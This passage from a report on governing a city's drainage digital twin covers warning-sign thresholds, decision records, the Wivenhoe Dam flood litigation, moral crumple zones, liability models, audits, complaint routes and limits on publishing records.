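The city should list the warning signs of failure before connecting the twin and give each one a threshold and a person who must respond. The thresholds below are invented, and a city would set its own from the errors it records in shadow mode. Where a row names the separate controller, the response is automatic, because the twin would otherwise keep acting on bad data until a person responded.

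| Warning sign | Possible failure | Threshold | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heartbeat stops | Stalled twin or alarm software | Two missed signals, one minute apart | The separate controller returns the stations to their fixed rules; the operator reads the water levels directly |
| An outside caller reports an event that is not in the log | Stale picture or failed alarms | One report | The operator checks an independent instrument before dismissing it |
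| Measured and predicted flow differ | Bad sensor, blockage or wrong model | More than 2 m³/s in two updates running | The separate controller returns the affected stations to their fixed rules; the operator looks for the cause |
| A sensor has a known fault | Wrong readings that may get worse | Any fault without a repair after 24 hours | The head of drainage suspends automatic control at that station |
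| The backup stops after the main system | Shared fault | Within 15 minutes | The operator uses the manual fallback; the contractor isolates the last input |
| Forecasts change sharply between updates | Event that may outrun people | Peak level changes by 30 cm twice in 15 minutes | The operator calls in a colleague and empties the storage tanks |
| Equipment moves without a logged command | Intrusion or a wiring fault | Any movement | The operator disconnects the twin and controls the equipment locally; the security team investigates |
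| Forecast errors keep falling on the same side | Drift | Cumulative sum above 10 cm | The model manager finds the cause; the assurance engineer decides whether to repeat the tests |
| Forecasts for old storms change after retraining | Control has altered the training data, or the model has changed unexpectedly | More than 5 cm in any of the 20 storms | The model manager restores the earlier version |
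| Real water levels do not follow a simulated action | The check shares the model's error | More than 10 cm after one small step | The separate controller stops the action; the model manager inspects the site |
| A harm outside the objective increases | Incomplete objective | Flow past the village exceeds its limit, or three complaints arrive in a month | The separate controller enforces the flow limit; the head of drainage reviews the objective with residents |
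| A linked agency marks its data as doubtful | Error passed between twins | Any such label | The operator stops using forecasts based on that data and calls the agency |

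## Keeping records and answering for harm

If one of these failures floods a home, the people affected will want to know whether anyone acted unreasonably. The answer may take years, and by then the contractor will have replaced the model and the operator will remember little of the night. The city therefore has to record each important decision as it happens, in enough detail for an outsider to judge it later. After the Brisbane flood of January 2011, courts had to judge how engineers had run Wivenhoe Dam with a live model, rain forecasts and a manual.

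### What to record

Srivastava and Bunge (2026), in *Digital Twins Are Not Enough. We Need Decision Twins*, propose a "decision receipt" for every consequential decision. The receipt states the decision, who authorised it and why, and links to the evidence. Officials would write it as part of making the decision, while their reasons are still clear. The paper is a short essay and does not report a trial.

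Srivastava and Bunge's main example is a city that finds an error in the drainage map it used during a flood. The city should correct its digital twin, but the receipt must keep the map that officials used, with the correction added and dated. If the city overwrote the old map, a reviewer might conclude that officials had ignored a correct one. Srivastava and Bunge also want the record to separate what the institution knew, what reached the official, and what anyone could reasonably have checked at the time.

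A digital twin makes it harder to reconstruct a past decision because it replaces its picture of the system at every update. Software may also fill gaps in the archive when late readings arrive, so the archive ends up with data the twin didn't have when it made the decision. To show which readings the twin had, the city should record when the sensor took each reading and when the twin received it.

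Here is a complete record for one opening of the overflow gate in the invented city.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authority | Decision register, entry B, version 6: approval required. The head of drainage signed it on 1 September. The operator is the person named on the rota for the night of 14 November |
| Alert | 2:10:00 a.m. The twin forecasts that the sewers will overfill, so the gate must be open by 2:22 |
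| Data the twin had | Level at the gate 2.21 m, taken and received at 2:09. Rain 18 mm an hour, taken at 2:05 and received at 2:08. A second rain gauge has been silent since 1:52, so the twin uses weather radar for that district |
| Model | Version 4.2, in service since 3 October. The city's archive holds a copy that runs, with its settings |
| Forecasts | At 2:10, a peak of 2.60 m (90% range 2.30 to 2.90), with a 71% chance of passing the 2.50 m overfill mark. At 2:15, a peak of 2.55 m (2.35 to 2.75), with a 66% chance |
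| Options | Open now: recommended. Wait for the 2:20 forecast: rejected, because the gate would open at 2:23. Speed up two pumps first: rejected, because the forecast peak falls by only 2 cm |
| What the operator saw | Water levels and the gate camera from 2:10:50. The operator recorded a first view of "unsure" at 2:13:20. The recommendation and options then stayed on the screen for 3 minutes 30 seconds |
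| Action | The operator approved one opening of up to 30 minutes at 2:16:50. The gate's position sensor reported it open at 2:17:50 |
| Override | The operator closed the gate at 2:38, about ten minutes early, because two sensors showed the level falling |
| Result | Peak level 2.44 m. No streets flooded. About 4,800 m³ of diluted sewage entered the river |
| Added on 20 November by the assurance engineer | The level sensor had read 8 cm too high since 10 November. With the correct level, the 2:15 forecast becomes 2.47 m, with a 40% chance of overfilling. A crew reported a loose sensor bracket on 11 November, but the report did not reach the control room |

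A reviewer can use this record to judge the operator and the department separately. The operator looked at the evidence, saw a 66% chance of sewage in the streets and had no sign that the sensor was wrong. The department had left a reported fault unrepaired for three days, although its own limit was 24 hours. The corrected 40% chance of flooding homes might still have justified opening the gate.

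The assurance engineer also has to find every other decision made between 10 and 20 November that relied on the sensor. Srivastava and Bunge recommend naming someone to review any of these decisions still in effect. They also distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it, since a record can clearly explain a bad decision. Records also have practical limits. For example, the log shows how long the recommendation was on the screen but not whether the operator read it.

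The twin produces about 2.5 million pump settings a year, too many for people to write a receipt for each one. Software can log the data and commands automatically. People should write receipts for the decisions behind the settings, such as approving the operating envelope, renewing it after 90 days or restarting the twin after a fault.

### The Wivenhoe Dam claim

Wivenhoe Dam stores drinking water for Brisbane and holds back floods. These purposes conflict because a full reservoir has no room for floodwater. In January 2011, four engineers managed releases from Wivenhoe and the smaller Somerset Dam upstream. Their model received data from more than 100 rain and river stations, but the engineers chose the releases themselves, so the model worked as a digital shadow.

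The NSW Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) describes the 86-page manual that the dam's engineers had to follow. If they predicted that the reservoir would peak above 68.5 metres, protecting urban areas took priority over keeping rural bridges open. Above 74 metres, protecting the dam came first. The engineers began releasing water on 7 January and held the flow to about 1,300 cubic metres a second for most of the next two days, which kept two bridges open. On 11 January the inflow reached 11,561 cubic metres a second, and they had to release more than 7,000 to protect the dam. The river could carry only about 4,000 past the Moggill gauge, just upstream of the urban areas, without damaging them.

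In 2014 Rodriguez & Sons, which owned a flooded sports shop, began a class action for more than 6,000 people and businesses. It argued that the engineers should have made room in the reservoir before the heaviest rain, as the forecasts and the manual required. The defendants were Seqwater, which owned the dams and employed two of the engineers; SunWater, a contractor that employed the senior engineer; and the State of Queensland, which employed the fourth. The claimants sued in New South Wales, but Queensland law governed the case.

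The plaintiffs won at trial in 2019. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019) attributes the outcome to "systemic failures to apply the Manual that they had drafted", rather than to reasonable mistakes in the heat of the moment. It also gives the dam's contribution to the peak flow at Moggill as 39% to 51%. The judge held each employer liable for its own engineers and divided the liability among the employers.

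| Defendant | Share at trial | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seqwater | 50% | Won its appeal in September 2021 and pays no damages |
| SunWater | 30% | Settled in 2021, jointly with the State, for A$440 million |
| State of Queensland | 20% | Settled jointly with SunWater |

The Queensland Audit Office's *Water 2021* (2021) confirms that Seqwater's successful appeal did not affect the settlement. InDaily Queensland's *Dam devastation* (2022) reports that the High Court, Australia's highest, refused to hear a further appeal by the flood victims. The claimants' law firm, Maurice Blackburn, says on its page *Queensland floods class action* that the settlement covered half of the liability for the claimants' losses, and that its administration ended in November 2024, nearly 14 years after the flood. Insurance News reports that SunWater also lost a claim against its insurers.

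### How the courts judged the engineers

The appeal judges applied a more lenient standard than the trial judge had. They set out a scale of four kinds of conduct: the right course, an understandable error of judgement, something a reasonable person would not have done, and something so unreasonable that no one in that position could consider it reasonable. Ordinary negligence begins at the third, but under section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act, a public authority is liable only for the fourth. Crown Law, the state government's lawyers, says in *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)* that the ruling gives public authorities more scope to defend negligence claims.

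But the lenient standard was not the only reason Seqwater won. The trial judge had read the manual as requiring engineers to predict the peak level as if they would release no water. At 1,300 cubic metres a second, one day's releases come to:

1,300 × 3,600 × 24 ≈ 112 million cubic metres

Leaving this out of the prediction adds almost a metre to a reservoir at 68.5 metres. The trial judge applied the assumption to four-day forecasts, which made the error about four times as large and would have led the engineers towards a more drastic strategy. The appeal judges held that the manual did not require the assumption. Without it, the main findings against Seqwater for 6 to 9 January failed.

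Both courts agreed that departing from the manual was not automatically negligent. The appeal judges treated the manual as a practical document written by engineers for engineers, and asked whether the engineers' conduct was consistent with a reasonable reading of it.

Both also held that the engineers had to use rain forecasts as well as measurements of rain that had already fallen. But the forecasts left much to judgement. The four-day forecast on 8 January was for 100 to 300 millimetres, and about half of the river's catchment lies below Wivenhoe. Rain above the dam would fill it, while rain below it would limit how much water the engineers could safely release. The legal question was therefore whether the engineers gave the forecasts reasonable weight, and a forecast's later accuracy did not settle that.

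The appeal judges considered professional practice, which helped Seqwater. Four experienced engineers had agreed on what to do, and Seqwater's two had followed the strategy of the senior engineer, who worked for SunWater. One of Seqwater's engineers accepted at trial that by 11 a.m. on 9 January the only reasonable decision was to release more water. The appeal judges agreed, but thought it unrealistic to expect one engineer to overrule the senior engineer alone. No witness had said that other dam operators would have found the engineers' conduct indefensible.

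The judges also avoided relying on hindsight. The city had flooded by 12 January, but on 7 January nobody could be sure that it would. Even with no releases from Wivenhoe, the flow at Moggill would have exceeded 5,000 cubic metres a second.

Records mattered because the engineers remembered little of what they had thought at the time. The trial judge rejected much of their testimony as self-justifying reconstruction, which left their situation reports and saved model runs as the better evidence. Rodriguez sued three years after the flood, so an organisation that deleted its logs after two years would have lost them by then. If anyone is harmed, the city should stop routinely deleting records until the time limit for claims has passed and any case has ended.

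### If software had chosen the releases

No court had to decide that question at Wivenhoe. The manual left the "no release" question open, but a programmer would have had to decide, probably years before the storm, whether to include future releases in the prediction. If that choice was unreasonable, it follows from the reasoning in the case that the negligence would lie in the design, the testing or the approval, and a court would need records of those stages as well as the log of the flood.

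The evidence about the releases themselves would probably be better. Experts could rerun the calculation from the saved model and data, so less would depend on memory. With a learned model, however, they might reproduce the decision exactly and still be unable to explain it.

A court would also find it harder to compare the conduct with professional practice. It can ask what a competent flood engineer would have done, but there may be no settled practice for supervising a twin. A public body might argue that its operators reasonably followed the software, much as Seqwater's engineers followed a senior colleague. That defence should depend on whether the body had good evidence that the software was dependable in such a storm. Agreement among four engineers is also stronger evidence than agreement among four programs that share one model.

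An employer is liable for its employees' negligence, but a program is not an employee. Claimants would have to show that the people who bought, configured or supervised the program were at fault, or rely on a law that makes the public body or supplier liable without fault.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame for harm involving an automated system can fall on the nearest operator, who may have had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

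One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. They had no direct display of the water level, and a tank they used as a guide misled them. Managers had also known about recurring blockages in the pipes. Journalists nevertheless blamed human error in early headlines.

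The Wivenhoe case fits this idea only in part. A public inquiry in 2012 recommended that Queensland's Crime and Misconduct Commission investigate three of the engineers. According to Australian Emergency Law's *Flood inquiry recommends further investigation against flood engineers* (2012), the referral concerned whether they had misled the inquiry about which strategy they were using, not how they had operated the dam. The Mail & Guardian reported that the inquiry also called the manual "ambiguous, unclear and difficult to use" and heard expert evidence that the engineers had reduced the flood almost as much as the manual allowed.

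The Crime and Misconduct Commission found no evidence of misconduct or crime. Its *CMC finalises examination of Wivenhoe Dam engineers' conduct* explains that the flowchart in the manual contradicted the manual's definition of one strategy, which could account for the engineers' conflicting statements. Australian Emergency Law's *What are inquiries meant to discover* (2012) quotes the commission's conclusion that if the senior engineer had announced and recorded the strategy, "a great deal of time could have been saved".

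The engineers faced public suspicion for problems that lay partly in the manual. But they had helped to write it and they controlled the gates, so they had far more influence than the operators Elish describes. They also did not have to pay the damages, because the claimants sued their employers. On appeal, Seqwater escaped liability partly because its engineers had followed another organisation's employee, which spread responsibility instead of concentrating it on the nearest person.

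An operator who has three seconds to approve each command from a twin would fit Elish's description much better. If an approval causes harm, investigators should first ask whether the operator had the time, information and authority to refuse it. An operator who had all three and ignored a clear warning is not a crumple zone in Elish's sense.

### Who should pay

| Model | What a flooded resident must show | Main advantage | Main weakness |
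|---|---|---|---|
| Operator pays | The operator was careless | Discourages recklessness | The operator can't afford the damages and may have had little control |
| Public body pays if at fault | The body or its staff fell below the legal standard | The body controls staffing, testing and the envelope | Proof is slow and expensive, and the standard may favour the body |
| Supplier pays for a defect | The software was defective and caused the damage | The supplier knows the software and can correct it for every customer | The cause may be the city's sensors or settings |
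| Strict liability | The twin's action caused the damage | No argument about negligence | May discourage useful action, and causation still has to be proved |
| Compensation without fault | The loss falls within the scheme | Can pay quickly | Does little to improve safety unless someone also investigates |

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for business, so a shop like Rodriguez's could not use it to claim compensation for its stock.

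Strict liability and no-fault schemes still have to separate damage caused by the twin from damage the storm would have caused anyway. At Wivenhoe, hundreds or perhaps thousands of properties would have flooded even if the engineers had followed the alternative releases proposed by the claimants' expert. A city that had to pay for damage caused by an open gate but not by a closed one would also have a financial reason to keep the gate shut, so any scheme should cover both.

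The burden of proof can matter as much as the standard. Mondaq's *High Court clarifies the tort of private nuisance* describes an Australian case about disruption to businesses along a construction route. The transport authority could not rely on its statutory powers because it had not shown that it took reasonable care or that the disruption was inevitable. A similar rule would suit a connected twin, since the city, not the resident, holds the logs. It would not have easily resolved the Wivenhoe case, where the nuisance claim failed at trial.

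The invented city would probably do best with a combination of approaches. It could quickly compensate households for modest losses, without proof of fault, when the twin's action or failure to act probably made the flooding worse. It could then recover the money from the supplier if the records show a defect. Larger claims would still go to court. The rule that protects operators from punishment for honest mistakes should also cover any damages awarded against them.

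### Investigation, audit and public registers

Aviation separates finding the cause of an accident from deciding who should pay or face punishment. Under international rules, the only purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent further accidents. Investigators secure the flight recorders, interview the people involved and publish recommendations. Those interviewed can speak more freely because the rules restrict how else their statements can be used.

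The Wivenhoe inquiry mixed these purposes. According to Water Power Magazine, it reopened its hearings and heard 27 witnesses over ten days about how the engineers had operated the dam and recorded their decisions. It then referred engineers to a commission that investigated crime. A witness in that position has good reason to say as little as possible. A city using a digital twin could protect what operators tell safety investigators but give the machine logs to both investigators and courts. The protection should not cover deliberate harm.

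Few countries have a permanent body that would investigate a drainage failure, although the Dutch Safety Board can examine accidents in almost any sector. Where no such body exists, the city should appoint an outside investigator before it connects the twin. The contract should let that investigator copy the logs within hours and question the supplier's engineers. The investigator should also examine near misses, because investigating only deaths would leave most of the evidence unused.

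Audit offices can find problems before anyone is hurt. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. An auditor of the drainage twin could pick 20 gate decisions at random and try to reconstruct each from its record. Even if all 20 records were complete, up to 14% of the city's other records might be incomplete, so the auditor should repeat the test each year.

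People can learn from public registers that a system exists. The Netherlands has a national algorithm register, and the UK requires central government departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools. These registers are mostly meant to help people understand software that affects decisions about individuals, so a city's pump controller may not appear in them. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk infrastructure systems to be registered nationally, but those registers may not be open to the public. The city can publish its own entry listing the equipment the twin controls, the decisions it may take alone, the official responsible, the date of the last change, and the number of overrides and failures.

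### When nobody made a decision about the resident

Suppose the twin sends more water downstream and floods a resident's garden in the village below the city. The resident has received no letter or refusal to appeal against, and data protection law probably doesn't help because the twin used no personal data. They also couldn't fill in a complaint form that asks for a decision number.

The city should instead accept an address and an approximate time. Its staff can then find every command that affected the river there and ask an independent engineer to estimate how high the water would have been without those commands. The engineer should use a separate model and state the uncertainty in the estimate. If the garden was under 30 centimetres of water and would otherwise have been under 10, the city can explain that its pumps probably added about 20 centimetres.

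Some complaints will be about the rule behind the commands, such as the maximum flow past the village. Residents need a chance to challenge that limit when the head of drainage renews the operating envelope. If the city rejects a complaint, it should tell the resident which ombudsman, regulator or court can review the decision. Residents also need a way to complain as a group, because each household's loss may be too small to justify hiring an engineer or a lawyer. At Wivenhoe, the claimants or their insurers had agreements with litigation funders, who pay for cases in return for a share of any award.

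### How much to publish

Complete records could help an intruder. Someone who knew that the twin raises an alarm at a 10-centimetre mismatch could feed it a reading that was wrong by 9 centimetres. But secrecy can also protect a poor system from criticism. Outsiders could not verify the reliability analysis of Rotterdam's storm surge barrier, and NESO cited security when the industry asked which instructions came from its optimiser.

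The city can give different people different levels of access:

- The public sees the register entry, yearly totals of overrides and failures, and a plain account of each serious incident.
- A resident with a complaint also sees the water levels, commands and reasons relevant to that flood.
- Investigators, auditors and courts see everything, including alarm thresholds, network details and the model itself, under rules of confidentiality.

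Delaying release solves part of the problem. The time a gate opened may be sensitive during a storm but rarely is six months later, while a network address may stay sensitive as long as the equipment is in use. The city should therefore decide item by item what to withhold, and give each restriction a reason and an expiry date. An outside reviewer with full access to the records should check those reasons, since the officials who want to withhold a record may be the ones it would embarrass.
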